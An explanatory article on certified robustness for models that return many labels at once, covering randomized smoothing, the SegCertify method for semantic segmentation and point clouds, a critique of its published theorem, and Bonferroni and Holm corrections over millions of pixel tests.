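# Certified semantic segmentation and collective certificates for many simultaneous predictions

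## Background: one input, many labels, and smoothing for a single label

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a model's input below a stated size can alter the model's output. Most research on these certificates concerns classifiers that return one label per input, such as the name of the object in a photograph. Other models return many labels at once, such as a class for every pixel of an image or every node of a graph. Certified semantic segmentation and collective certificates extend robustness certificates to these models. Both build largely on randomized smoothing, in which an ordinary model labels many noisy copies of an input and the most frequent label becomes the answer.

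### Two tasks with many outputs

Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel of an image to one class from a fixed list. Cityscapes, a standard benchmark of traffic scenes, scores models on 19 classes. Its images are 1024 by 2048 pixels, so a model makes about 2.1 million predictions per image.

Node classification assigns a label to each node of a graph, where edges join the nodes and each node carries a list of features. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and the task is to label each paper with its subject area. The usual models are graph neural networks. Each layer updates a node from its direct neighbours, so after k layers a node's label depends only on the part of the graph within k steps of it. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023; first presented at a conference in 2021) lists part-of-speech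 tagging and the recognition of names in text as other tasks of this form. In each case a single input x yields a vector of labels f₁(x), …, f_N(x), and each component f_i is an ordinary classifier of the same input.

A small change to that shared input can make most of the labels wrong at once. In *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022) looked for the smallest change to an image that makes a segmentation model mislabel at least 99% of its pixels. Their algorithm treats each pixel as a separate constraint, with a weight that it adjusts at each step, and gradually drops the hardest 1% of constraints. The attack succeeded against DeepLabV3+, a widely used segmentation network, on every Cityscapes image they tried, without changing any colour value by more than 0.55 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The model's mean intersection over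 union, a score that reaches 100% for a perfect segmentation, fell to 2.1%.

The altered images, however, are not valid 8-bit files. In the median case the largest change was 0.24 of an 8-bit step, so rounding to whole steps would erase it. The attack is therefore more realistic for someone who can feed numbers directly into the network than for someone who edits a saved image. Larger changes can survive rounding, and *Segment (Almost) Nothing* (2023) reports that changes of at most one full step cut the score of Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, from 59.86% to 16.71%.

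A failed attack, however, proves little about a model's robustness. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) tests the same algorithm on a model trained to resist attacks. With changes of up to 32 steps allowed, the algorithm failed to reach the 99% target on 77% of the images. A rival attack that used fewer iterations reached it on all of them. From the first result alone, the model would have seemed fairly robust. A certificate does not depend on the attacker's skill, because it covers every perturbation within the stated size, including those that no known algorithm can find.

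### What the attacker may change

A proof of this kind needs an exact description of the attacker. A test-time perturbation, or evasion attack, changes the input of a trained model but not its training data or weights. The adversarial budget is the total amount of change the attacker may make. Certificates normally cover attackers with full knowledge of the model, since a guarantee that relied on secrecy would fail if the model's details leaked.

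For images the usual measure of change is the ℓ2 norm. With δ for the perturbation and colour values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …),

where the sum runs over every colour value in the image. To give a sense of scale, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that a norm of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps or 1000 pixels by 8. Rony and colleagues used a different measure, the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value.

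Graph features and edges are often binary, so the natural measure of an attack is the ℓ0 count, the number of bits the attacker flips. Schuchardt and colleagues set separate limits on features added, features deleted, edges added and edges deleted. They can also limit the changes at each node or the number of nodes the attacker controls. *AuditVotes* (2025), a defence for graph networks, uses a simpler budget of at most r_a added and r_d deleted edges among the existing nodes.

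A local attack on a graph tries to change the label of one chosen node, while a global attack tries to change as many labels as possible. Local attacks can succeed with few edge changes. On OGB-arXiv, a large citation graph, *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the strongest of three test-time attacks causes a standard graph network to misclassify about 37% of nodes with a budget of one edge and about 59% with five. This budget presumably applies to each target node separately, since changing one edge can hardly affect a third of a large graph. A global attacker has one budget for the whole graph.

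### Randomized smoothing for one label

Smoothing begins with a base classifier f, an ordinary model about which the method assumes nothing. Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ goes onto every input value, and the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often under this noise:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The probability of that most frequent class is the top-class probability p. Cohen and colleagues proved that if p exceeds one half, then g(x + δ) = g(x) for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

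R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The general form of the theorem also uses the probability p_B of the runner-up class and gives the certified radius R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Since p_B is at most 1 − p, replacing p_B with 1 − p gives the shorter formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p), whose radius is never larger than the general one.

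The proof works through a worst case. A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies from x to x + δ, and the two clouds overlap. All that anyone knows about f is that it returns the top class on a share p of the first cloud. Some hypothetical classifier with this property must return the top class on the smallest possible share of the second cloud. An argument close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result on statistical tests, identifies it as a classifier with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share on the second cloud is

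Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

and this stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p). The real f can do no worse. The argument also shows that the bound is tight: since the flat-boundary classifier is itself a possible base classifier, no larger radius follows from p alone.

For a fixed p, the radius grows with σ, but more noise also hides the content of the image and lowers p. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy images. The choice of σ still trades off small radii for many inputs against large radii for few.

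Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling, in two rounds:

1. It runs f on a small number n₀ of noisy copies (100 in the 2019 experiments) and takes the most frequent label as its guess.
2. It draws a fresh and much larger sample of n copies (100,000 in those experiments), counts how many times k the guessed label appears, and turns k into a lower bound on p.

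The rounds must use separate samples. If a label came first in a sample partly by chance, its frequency in that sample would overstate its probability, and reusing the sample would bias the bound upward.

The lower bound comes from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It is the value p_low that solves

P(Binomial(n, p_low) ≥ k) = α,

where α is the error rate that the user accepts. If the true probability were below p_low, a count of k or more would turn up with a probability below α. The bound therefore holds with confidence 1 − α, and so does the radius that follows from it. With α = 0.001, the value that Cohen and colleagues used, the procedure certifies a false radius in at most one run in a thousand. When p_low does not exceed one half there is no proof to offer, and the procedure abstains, meaning that it returns no label.

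For σ = 0.25 and a lower bound of 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. With α = 0.001, the label needs roughly 93% of the votes in a sample of 1000 to reach that bound, or 90.3% in a sample of 100,000.

A radius of 0.32 covers a change of 82 steps to one colour value, or of 8 steps to each of a hundred values. Spread evenly over the 6.3 million colour values of a Cityscapes image, it allows about 0.03 of a step each, far below the 0.55 that Rony and colleagues' attack needed at most. That attack could have an ℓ2 norm of up to 5.4, so a certificate of 0.32 would not exclude it. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) shows a hand-picked Cityscapes example in which a perturbation within that radius, with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.16, badly distorts the output of an undefended network.

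The sample size limits the certified radius. If all n copies receive the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is α^(1/n), however stable the model is. For σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, the maximum bound is 0.933 with 100 copies and 0.99993 with 100,000, which gives maximum radii of 0.375 and about 0.95. Using 1,000 times as many copies makes the maximum radius about 2.5 times as large. In 2019, certifying a single label for one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds.

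### Scoring models that return many labels

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the correct label. It flatters a model that ignores rare classes. The intersection over union (IoU) of a class c corrects for this by comparing the set P_c of pixels that the model assigns to c with the set G_c that truly belongs to it:

IoU_c = |P_c ∩ G_c| / |P_c ∪ G_c|.

The mIoU is the mean of the IoU over all classes. Suppose an image is 95% road and 5% pedestrian, and a model labels every pixel as road. Its pixel accuracy is 95%, but its IoU is 0.95 for road and 0 for pedestrian, so its mIoU is only 0.475.

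Published mIoU figures are not always comparable, because researchers average in different ways. Fischer and colleagues compute the IoU for each image and class and average over both, whereas a common alternative pools the pixels of all images before averaging over classes. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) compares image-wise and class-wise averages and reports a gap between them under attack, which suggests a bias related to object size. Rony and colleagues avoided mIoU as their measure of success because it is biased towards small regions, and counted wrong pixels instead.

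Certificates have two further scores. The certified ratio is the share of outputs whose labels are provably stable against a given budget. Certified accuracy is the share of outputs that are both provably stable and correct, and *AuditVotes* uses the same definition for nodes. The two can differ widely, because a certificate bounds the distance to a change of label but doesn't establish that the label is correct. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that returns the same class for every input, with a fixed top-class probability of 0.75. This classifier is useless, yet its certified ratio is 100% at any radius up to 0.67σ. Certified accuracy reveals the problem, but calculating it requires known true labels, such as those in a test set.

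Both scores depend on the budget, so a figure is meaningful only when reported with one. The ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, which return one label per image, had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and 19% at radius 2.0, against ordinary accuracies of 67% and 57%. Segmentation research has no single agreed way to set the budget. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) distinguishes the lowest score that an attacker can force within a given budget from the smallest budget that forces the score below a given level. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the first, and Rony and colleagues use an attack to measure the second.

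### From one label to many

Smoothing extends easily to many labels. The base classifier already labels every pixel or node of each noisy copy, so one set of samples can serve for N separate certificates, one for each f_i. For graphs, the noise has to flip bits, since Gaussian noise makes little sense on binary entries. Having many labels also raises two questions that don't come up with a single label.

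Each certificate may fail with probability α. Fischer and colleagues point out that the general bound on the family-wise error rate, the probability that at least one of N certificates fails, is N·α. With α = 0.001, this bound reaches 1 at 1,000 outputs. A Cityscapes image has two million outputs, and if every test ran at its full error rate, about 2,100 certificates would be false. Testing each output at α/N restores the joint guarantee but reduces the lower bounds, so the procedure needs more samples to avoid abstaining.

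If we certify each output separately and count those that pass, we allow the attacker to choose a different perturbed input for each output. In fact, the attacker can submit only one input. Schuchardt and colleagues give the example of a graph in which attacking some nodes requires certain edges to be present, while attacking others requires the same edges to be absent. No single graph allows both attacks, so the number of labels that must survive any single perturbation may be far higher than the number certified separately.

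## Certifying each pixel and abstaining on the unstable ones

Fischer and colleagues first considered two direct ways to extend Cohen and colleagues' procedure from a single label to a label for every pixel, but a single unstable pixel can make either one fail. They then proposed SegCertify, which avoids this problem by leaving unstable pixels unlabeled.

### Two direct methods and one bad pixel

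Joint classification treats the whole mask, the full set of pixel labels, as a single class. With 19 possible labels for each of N pixels, there are 19ᴺ possible masks, and the procedure for certifying one label applies to them unchanged. But masks that differ in one pixel count as different classes, and noise nearly always changes the predicted label of some pixel. The most frequent mask therefore rarely appears on half of the noisy copies, which certification requires, so the procedure can rarely certify anything.

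Individual classification certifies every pixel separately and reports the smallest of the N radii for the whole image. If it abstains on one pixel, it abstains on the whole image.

Fischer and colleagues measured both effects on synthetic data. Their toy model assigns one of two classes to each of 100 components. It labels each of 99 components correctly with probability 1 − γ, and the remaining "bad" component with probability 1 − 5γ. They raised γ from 0 to 0.1 and repeated the experiment 600 times, with 100 noisy copies in each round of sampling and α = 0.001.

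Joint classification failed almost as soon as γ rose above 0. At γ = 0.01, if errors are independent, a fully correct mask appears with probability 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.95, or about 0.35. The procedure therefore abstains, even though every component is correct at least 95% of the time.

Individual classification kept working at larger values of γ. To keep the joint error rate at 0.001, it runs each of the 100 tests at a level of 0.00001. At that level, a label needs at least 72 of 100 votes to show that its probability exceeds one half. When γ is 0.08, the bad component is right 60% of the time and gets about 60 votes, so the procedure nearly always abstains on it. The image then loses the certificates of the other 99 components, which are each right 92% of the time. More samples let the method work at a somewhat larger γ, but at γ = 0.1 the bad component is right only half the time, so no number of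 samples can show that its probability exceeds one half.

### SegCertify step by step

SegCertify replaces the smoothed classifier with a stricter model, which returns a label only where the top-class probability exceeds a fixed threshold τ between one half and 1. For pixel i,

g_i^τ(x) = c if P(f_i(x + ε) = c) > τ for some class c, and ⊘ otherwise,

where ⊘ stands for abstention. Since τ is at least one half, no more than one class can qualify. As with a single label, the procedure estimates these probabilities by sampling:

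1. The user fixes σ, τ and α before any sampling.
2. The base classifier labels n₀ noisy copies of the image (10 in the image experiments), and the most frequent label at each pixel becomes the guess for that pixel.
3. The base classifier labels n fresh copies (100 in most of those experiments), and the procedure counts the votes n_i for the guess at pixel i.
4. For each pixel the procedure computes a p-value, P(Binomial(n, τ) ≥ n_i). This is the probability of at least n_i votes for a label whose true probability is only τ.
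5. A correction for multiple tests, such as Bonferroni's or Holm's, takes all N p-values and decides which pixels pass, so that the family-wise error rate stays below α.
6. Pixels that pass keep their label, all others receive ⊘, and the whole mask receives one common radius R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

With probability at least 1 − α, every pixel that keeps its label really does have a top-class probability above τ.

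One setting in the experiments, σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, gives a radius of 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.25 × 0.674 ≈ 0.17. A pixel tested alone with α = 0.001 needs 89 of 100 votes to pass. Correcting for many pixels raises that number.

A pixel can receive ⊘ for three reasons. Its top-class probability may be τ or less, the first round may have produced the wrong guess, or the second round may have produced too few votes. A wrong guess almost never breaks the guarantee, because the guessed label then has a low probability and fails its test. The method therefore tends to abstain rather than certify a wrong label, but the proof does not limit how often it abstains unnecessarily. It could abstain on every pixel and still satisfy the guarantee.

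The toy data illustrate these needless abstentions. With 100 copies per round, SegCertify avoided the all-or-nothing failures of the direct methods, but its share of certified components also fell as γ rose, probably because of the second round. At the strictest step of the correction, a component needs 93 votes out of 100 to pass, and at γ = 0.1 a good component gets about 90. Fischer and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to wrong guesses in the first round, but a component that is right 90% of the time practically never loses the overall vote among 100 copies. With 1,000 copies per round, SegCertify certified nearly every component.

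Because all certified pixels share one radius, a pixel with a top-class probability of 0.99 receives a radius of 0.17 instead of the 0.58 it would have on its own. Raising τ increases the radius for the whole mask, but it also causes more abstentions and requires more samples. With τ = 0.95, for example, even 100 unanimous votes give a p-value of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, which is too high for α = 0.001. Fischer and colleagues used 500 copies at that threshold.

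### Where the published theorem goes too far

The theorem behind SegCertify states that if pixel i has a label at x, then

g_i^τ(x + δ) = g_i^τ(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ σΦ⁻¹(τ).

The proof applies the result of Cohen and colleagues to each pixel, with τ in place of the top-class probability. That result guarantees that the label's probability stays above one half at x + δ, which is enough for the smoothed classifier because it returns the most frequent label whatever its margin. The thresholded model returns a label only if the label's probability exceeds τ, and the proof does not show that this holds at x + δ.

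The gap follows from the worst-case formula in the previous section, under which a perturbation δ can lower a top-class probability p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). Suppose that p = 0.76, τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. Then Φ⁻¹(0.76) is about 0.706, and a perturbation at the full certified radius subtracts 0.674, leaving 0.032. The probability can therefore fall to Φ(0.032), or about 0.51, where the label still has a majority but the thresholded model abstains. A perturbation of norm 0.008, about a twentieth of the certified radius, is enough to lower this pixel's probability to the threshold. A base classifier with a flat decision boundary reaches the worst case, so the theorem as stated is false.

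Two weaker statements do hold for every δ inside the radius. The smoothed classifier returns the same label at x + δ as at x, and the thresholded model returns either that label or ⊘. The thresholded model can't return a different label because the original class keeps more than half of the probability, so no other class can exceed τ. An attacker within the budget can therefore make the model abstain on a certified pixel, but can't make it return a different label.

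Fischer and colleagues give no condition that also rules out abstention, but the same formula yields one. The worst-case probability must stay above τ, so

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) > τ, which means p > Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + ‖δ‖₂/σ).

At the full radius ‖δ‖₂ = σΦ⁻¹(τ), the condition becomes p > Φ(2Φ⁻¹(τ)). The top-class probability must then exceed about 0.911 for τ = 0.75 and about 0.9995 for τ = 0.95. The condition can also be used with two thresholds, a lower τ for returning a label and a higher τ′ for certifying it. A label certified at τ′ is then still returned, without abstention, up to a radius of σ(Φ⁻¹(τ′) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). If τ = 1/2, this reduces to the ordinary radius σΦ⁻¹(τ′).

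The stricter guarantee requires more samples. Showing that a single pixel exceeds 0.9995 with α = 0.001 takes about 14,000 unanimous votes, whereas Fischer and colleagues drew 500 copies at τ = 0.95. Even at τ = 0.75, they drew only 100 copies, and establishing 0.911 for any pixel of a Cityscapes image would take at least about 230 unanimous votes after the correction for two million tests. The condition also covers only the ideal thresholded model. In practice, SegCertify would run on the perturbed image with a finite sample, and it can abstain on a pixel whose true probability is above τ.

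Nobody seems to have pointed out the error. The proceedings page for Fischer and colleagues shows no erratum. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) and *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) both restate the theorem unchanged. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) explicitly gives the strong reading, that the top-class probability is at least τ at every point within the radius, which the 0.76 example contradicts.

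The practical damage is limited to how the scores should be interpreted, because the algorithm, its labels and its radius remain sound for the majority vote. A certified accuracy of 0.88 at radius 0.17 is a valid lower bound for a system that returns the majority label on the attacked image, but not for one that runs SegCertify on the attacked image and counts each ⊘ as a mistake, since an attacker may have pushed some of the certified pixels below the threshold.

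In deployment, the input image may already be perturbed. If SegCertify labels a pixel in that image, every image within the certified radius has the same majority label at that pixel, including the clean original if the attacker stayed within the radius. If the attacker exceeded the radius, the certificate does not indicate this. As Cullen and colleagues point out, an adversarial input can itself be certified for its wrong label.

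### Results on images

For Cityscapes, Fischer and colleagues used HRNetV2, a segmentation network that processes an image at several resolutions in parallel. They trained it on images with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25 and evaluated it on every fifth test image, 100 in total. The second dataset, Pascal Context, has 59 foreground classes and images resized to 480 by 480 pixels.

The table gives some of their results. "Undefended" is the network after ordinary training, and "base" is the noise-trained network run once without smoothing. The other rows are SegCertify with α = 0.001. Scale is the factor by which the image shrinks before the network labels it. The certificate always applies to the full-size mask.

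| Dataset and scale | Model | Radius | Accuracy | mIoU | Abstained | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, 1.0 | undefended | none | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0% | 0.5 |
| Cityscapes, 1.0 | base | none | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0% | 0.5 |
| Cityscapes, 1.0 | σ = 0.25, τ = 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 11% | 93 |
| Cityscapes, 1.0 | σ = 0.33, τ = 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 20% | 93 |
| Cityscapes, 1.0 | σ = 0.50, τ = 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 40% | 92 |
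| Cityscapes, 0.5 | σ = 0.50, τ = 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 10% | 76 |
| Cityscapes, 0.25 | σ = 0.50, τ = 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 20% | 230 |
| Pascal Context, 1.0 | undefended | none | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0% | 0.2 |
| Pascal Context, 1.0 | base | none | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0% | 0.2 |
| Pascal Context, 1.0 | σ = 0.25, τ = 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 22% | 19 |
| Pascal Context, 1.0 | σ = 0.50, τ = 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 41% | 18 |

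Most of the drop in performance comes from training on noise, not from certification. On Cityscapes at full scale, noisy training lowers the mIoU from 0.81 to 0.57. Certification then lowers accuracy by three points but raises the mIoU slightly, to 0.59. Abstaining can raise the mIoU because a wrong label counts against both the true class and the predicted class, while ⊘ counts only against the true class. The increase means that many abstentions replace errors.

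At σ = 0.5, twice the noise level used in training, the full-scale model's accuracy drops to 0.34. At half scale, with the same noise on the input, its accuracy is 0.86. Fischer and colleagues explain that shrinking the image acts as a natural denoising step. If the resizing averages each block of four pixels, it halves the standard deviation of the noise to 0.25, the level used in training.

Accuracy also depends on the threshold τ. With 300 copies at quarter scale, it declines gradually until τ reaches about 0.92, then drops sharply because of the limited sample size. A pixel with 300 unanimous votes has a p-value of τ³⁰⁰, and the correction for two million pixels requires the first pixel that passes to have a p-value below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Once τ exceeds about 0.93, no pixel can meet this requirement, however stable the model is.

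SegCertify is also slow. A single run of the network took 0.5 seconds on a consumer graphics card of the time, while SegCertify took 93 seconds. About 30 of those were spent computing p-values, in code that had not been optimised for speed, and nearly all of the rest were spent sampling. Combining the network's predictions at six scales and on mirrored images took 1,041 seconds and was no more accurate than using full scale alone.

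A later test with a different network reached a similar score. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* reports SegCertify on 100 Cityscapes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, with DeepLabV3 as the base classifier and abstentions counted as errors. At radius 0.17, the best setting reached a certified accuracy of 84.8% with 120 runs of the network and about 63 seconds per image. With only 60 runs, the best certified accuracy was 38.9%, at σ = 0.4, because even 60 unanimous votes could not certify a pixel at this radius with any of the smaller noise levels tested. Certification therefore required noise that the network handled badly.

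*Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) reports significantly better scores than the 2021 work on the same two datasets, after adding a model that removes the noise before segmentation.

### Results on point clouds

SegCertify also works on data without pixels. Fischer and colleagues applied it to ShapeNet, a collection of three-dimensional models of objects from 16 categories. Each input is a set of 2,048 points on an object's surface, and the task is to assign every point to a part, such as an aircraft's wing or engine. The researchers scaled each object so that its farthest point lies at distance 1 from the centre, and added noise to the coordinates. In one version of the task, the network also receives the direction of the surface at each point, without added noise.

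With surface directions, a network trained at σ = 0.25 had an accuracy of 0.86 without smoothing. SegCertify with 1,000 copies and τ = 0.75 certified 0.78 of the points correctly, certified a wrong label for 6%, and abstained on 16%. Without surface directions, accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.62, with 32% abstentions. With surface directions and τ = 0.99, for a radius of 0.58, the method needed 10,000 copies and more than eight minutes per object, and certified only 0.39 of the points correctly.

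The drop is steeper than on images. Fischer and colleagues suggest this is because noise on a coordinate moves the point, perhaps onto a different part of the object, which can change its correct label. Noise on a colour value leaves the pixel where it is. This would also explain why accuracy falls gradually on ShapeNet as τ rises but abruptly on Cityscapes, since the top-class probabilities are spread out for points but close to 1 for most pixels.

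Another experiment replaced additive noise with random rotations of the object. With a network that had no special training for rotations, the method certified 69% of the points correctly and abstained on 16%. The radius was 0.085 radians (about 5 degrees), measured as the norm of the three rotation angles.

### Where the abstentions fall

The model abstains mostly where regions of different classes meet. The predicted outline shifts slightly from one noisy copy of the image to the next, so a pixel beside the edge of a car may be labelled car in some copies and road in others. The model also tends to abstain in areas that the base model labels wrongly and in parts of the image that belong to no scored class, such as the bonnet of the car that carries the camera. Abstentions on unscored pixels don't lower the accuracy, which is one reason the model can abstain at a rate of 11% and still have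 an accuracy of 0.88.

Abstention presumably removes a larger share of the pixels in small or thin objects, because a distant pedestrian or a pole consists largely of edge pixels, while a road has few for its area. A single abstention rate for the whole image would hide this difference.

Anani and colleagues found that predictions for unstable pixels often switch between related classes, such as car and truck, or rider and person. The base model may then consistently predict some kind of vehicle, even though no single class exceeds τ.

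### What a radius of 0.17 means in pixel values

The radius limits the ℓ2 norm of the whole perturbation, so its meaning depends on the scale of the colour values and on how many of them the attacker changes. Fischer and colleagues certify a radius of 0.1686. Their attack keeps colour values between 0 and 1 and measures the perturbation on that scale, so the radius equals 43 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

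| How the attacker spends the budget on a Cityscapes image | Largest change to each affected value |
|---|---|
| One colour value of one pixel | 43 steps |
| All three colour values of one pixel | 25 steps |
| 1,848 colour values (616 whole pixels) | 1 step |
| All 6.3 million colour values | 0.017 of a step |

Turning one pixel from black to white takes a perturbation of norm √3, or about 1.73. That is larger than the certified radius and also larger than 0.82, the largest Cityscapes radius in the 2021 experiments. A sticker on a road sign changes thousands of pixels by many steps, so it is far outside both radii. Faint, carefully optimised changes, such as the perturbation of norm 0.16 in the previous section's example, fall within the certified radius.

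The same radius allows a smaller change per colour value on larger images. A radius of 0.17 spread evenly over a Pascal Context image allows about 0.05 of a step per value, three times as much as on Cityscapes. The total norm of the noise, however, grows with the number of values. With σ = 0.25, the noise on each colour value has a standard deviation of about 64 steps, and the whole noise vector for a Cityscapes image has a norm of about 627. The base classifier must therefore label pixels consistently under random changes whose norm is about 3,700 times the certified radius.

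These conversions assume that the noise is added to the image before normalisation, in which most vision networks subtract a mean from each colour value and divide by a standard deviation of about 0.225. If the noise were added afterwards, σ and the radius would apply to the normalised values, and the radius on the original scale would be about 0.04, or 10 steps on a single colour value.

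## Controlling the error over millions of simultaneous tests

SegCertify certifies a pixel when a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the pixel's top-class probability is τ or less. A type I error is a false certification, in which the pixel receives a label although the probability does not exceed τ. A type II error is a false abstention, in which the pixel receives ⊘ although the probability exceeds τ. The procedure limits only the rate of false certifications.

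The union bound limits the family-wise error rate to Nα by adding up the error rates of the separate tests. This limit is often loose, because a pixel with a top-class probability above τ cannot produce a type I error and a pixel far below τ almost never does. The risk comes mainly from pixels at or just below the threshold. If 1,000 such pixels had independent votes, and each test used its full error rate of 0.001, the probability of at least one false certification would be 63%.

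### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction tests every pixel at level α/N, so that the N chances of error add up to at most α. The Holm correction, which dates from 1979, starts at the same level but relaxes it along the way:

1. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. It compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), and so on, up to α for the largest.
3. It stops at the first p-value above its level, and rejects only the hypotheses that came before.

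Suppose that four tests give the p-values 0.001, 0.014, 0.02 and 0.04, and that α is 0.05.

| p-value | Bonferroni level | Holm level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.014 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 |
| 0.02 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| 0.04 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni rejects only the first hypothesis, while Holm rejects all four. If the second p-value had been 0.017, Holm would have stopped there with one rejection, even though 0.02 and 0.04 are below their own levels.

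*Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* (Lehmann and Romano, 2005) gives a short proof that Holm's relaxed levels still keep the probability of any wrong certification at or below α. Suppose m of the N pixels have a top-class probability of τ or less, so that certifying any of them would be an error. Before Holm reaches the first of these pixels in its sorted list, it can have certified at most the N − m others. At least m pixels therefore remain, and the level at that step is at most α/m. Holm can make an error only if at least one of the m pixels has a p-value of α/m or less, and the probability of that is at most m × α/m = α.

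Neither argument assumes that the tests are independent. SegCertify uses the same noisy copies for every pixel, so a copy that blurs the edge of a car changes the votes of many neighbouring pixels at once. Each pixel's p-value is still valid because the noise is independent from copy to copy, and the union bound holds however the errors of different pixels overlap.

Overlap makes the corrections too conservative. If all N pixels always received the same votes, one test would be enough, and Bonferroni's joint error rate would be α/N instead of α. But Lehmann and Romano prove that none of Holm's levels can be raised without some assumption about the dependence, because for each level there is a pattern of dependence that makes the joint error rate equal to α. Some methods estimate the dependence by resampling the data, but Fischer and colleagues consider them infeasible for so many pixels.

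### How many noisy copies a certificate needs

The strongest evidence that n copies can give is a unanimous vote, which has a p-value of τⁿ. The smallest p-value must pass at level α/N, so a procedure can certify something only if

τⁿ ≤ α/N, which means n ≥ ln(N/α) / ln(1/τ).

A Cityscapes image has N = 2,097,152 pixels, so ln(N/α) is about 21.46 at α = 0.001. A threshold of 0.75 then requires at least 75 copies, and a threshold of 0.95 at least 419.

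Holm's method cannot lower this minimum. It first compares the smallest p-value with α/N, the same level as in Bonferroni's method, and certifies nothing if that comparison fails. It uses looser levels only after at least one pixel has passed at α/N.

This minimum causes the sudden drop in accuracy on Cityscapes just past τ = 0.92. With 300 copies, the strictest step allows three dissenting votes at τ = 0.90, one at 0.92 and none at 0.93.

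The number of samples needed to test each pixel at α/N depends on the number of pixels N only through its logarithm. The increase is therefore milder than Fischer and colleagues suggest when they call this correction prohibitive, or than *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* suggests when it repeats that certifying every pixel jointly takes too many samples. A single pixel tested alone at α = 0.001 needs 25 unanimous votes for τ = 0.75, and correcting for two million pixels triples that number. For an unstable pixel the factor is about four. A pixel with a top-class probability of 0.80 has an even chance of passing τ = 0.75 with about 720 copies if tested alone, and with about 2,800 after the correction. Both numbers are large mostly because the pixel's probability is close to the threshold.

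Because of the same logarithm, extending the guarantee from one image to many takes few extra copies. Fischer and colleagues control the error within each image, so over 100 test images at α = 0.001, the chance that at least one contains a false certificate may be as high as 10%. Treating 1,000 images as a single family of two billion tests would raise the minimum number of copies at τ = 0.75 only from 75 to 99.

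With a fixed number of copies, the correction limits the radius any output can receive. The next table compares an output tested alone with one of the 2,097,152 outputs of a Cityscapes image, for σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. The highest bound is the lower bound on the top-class probability when all copies vote for the same class.

| Noisy copies | Highest bound, tested alone | Largest radius | Highest bound, one of 2,097,152 | Largest radius |
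|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 | 0.807 | 0.22 |
| 300 | 0.977 | 0.50 | 0.931 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | 0.9788 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 | 0.9979 | 0.71 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 | 0.99979 | 0.88 |

The correction takes away about 40% of the largest radius at 100 copies but only about 8% at 100,000.

### How much Holm gains

Once a share s of the pixels has passed, Holm's level is α/(N(1 − s)), which is twice α/N after half the pixels have passed and ten times α/N after 90%. Because vote counts are whole numbers, a higher level helps only when it admits one more dissenting vote.

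With 100 copies and τ = 0.75, a Cityscapes pixel needs 98 votes under Bonferroni. Under Holm, 97 votes are enough once about 77% of the pixels have at least 98, and 96 are enough only once more than 97% of the pixels have passed. Almost all the pixels that Holm adds therefore have exactly 97 votes, and most images have few such pixels.

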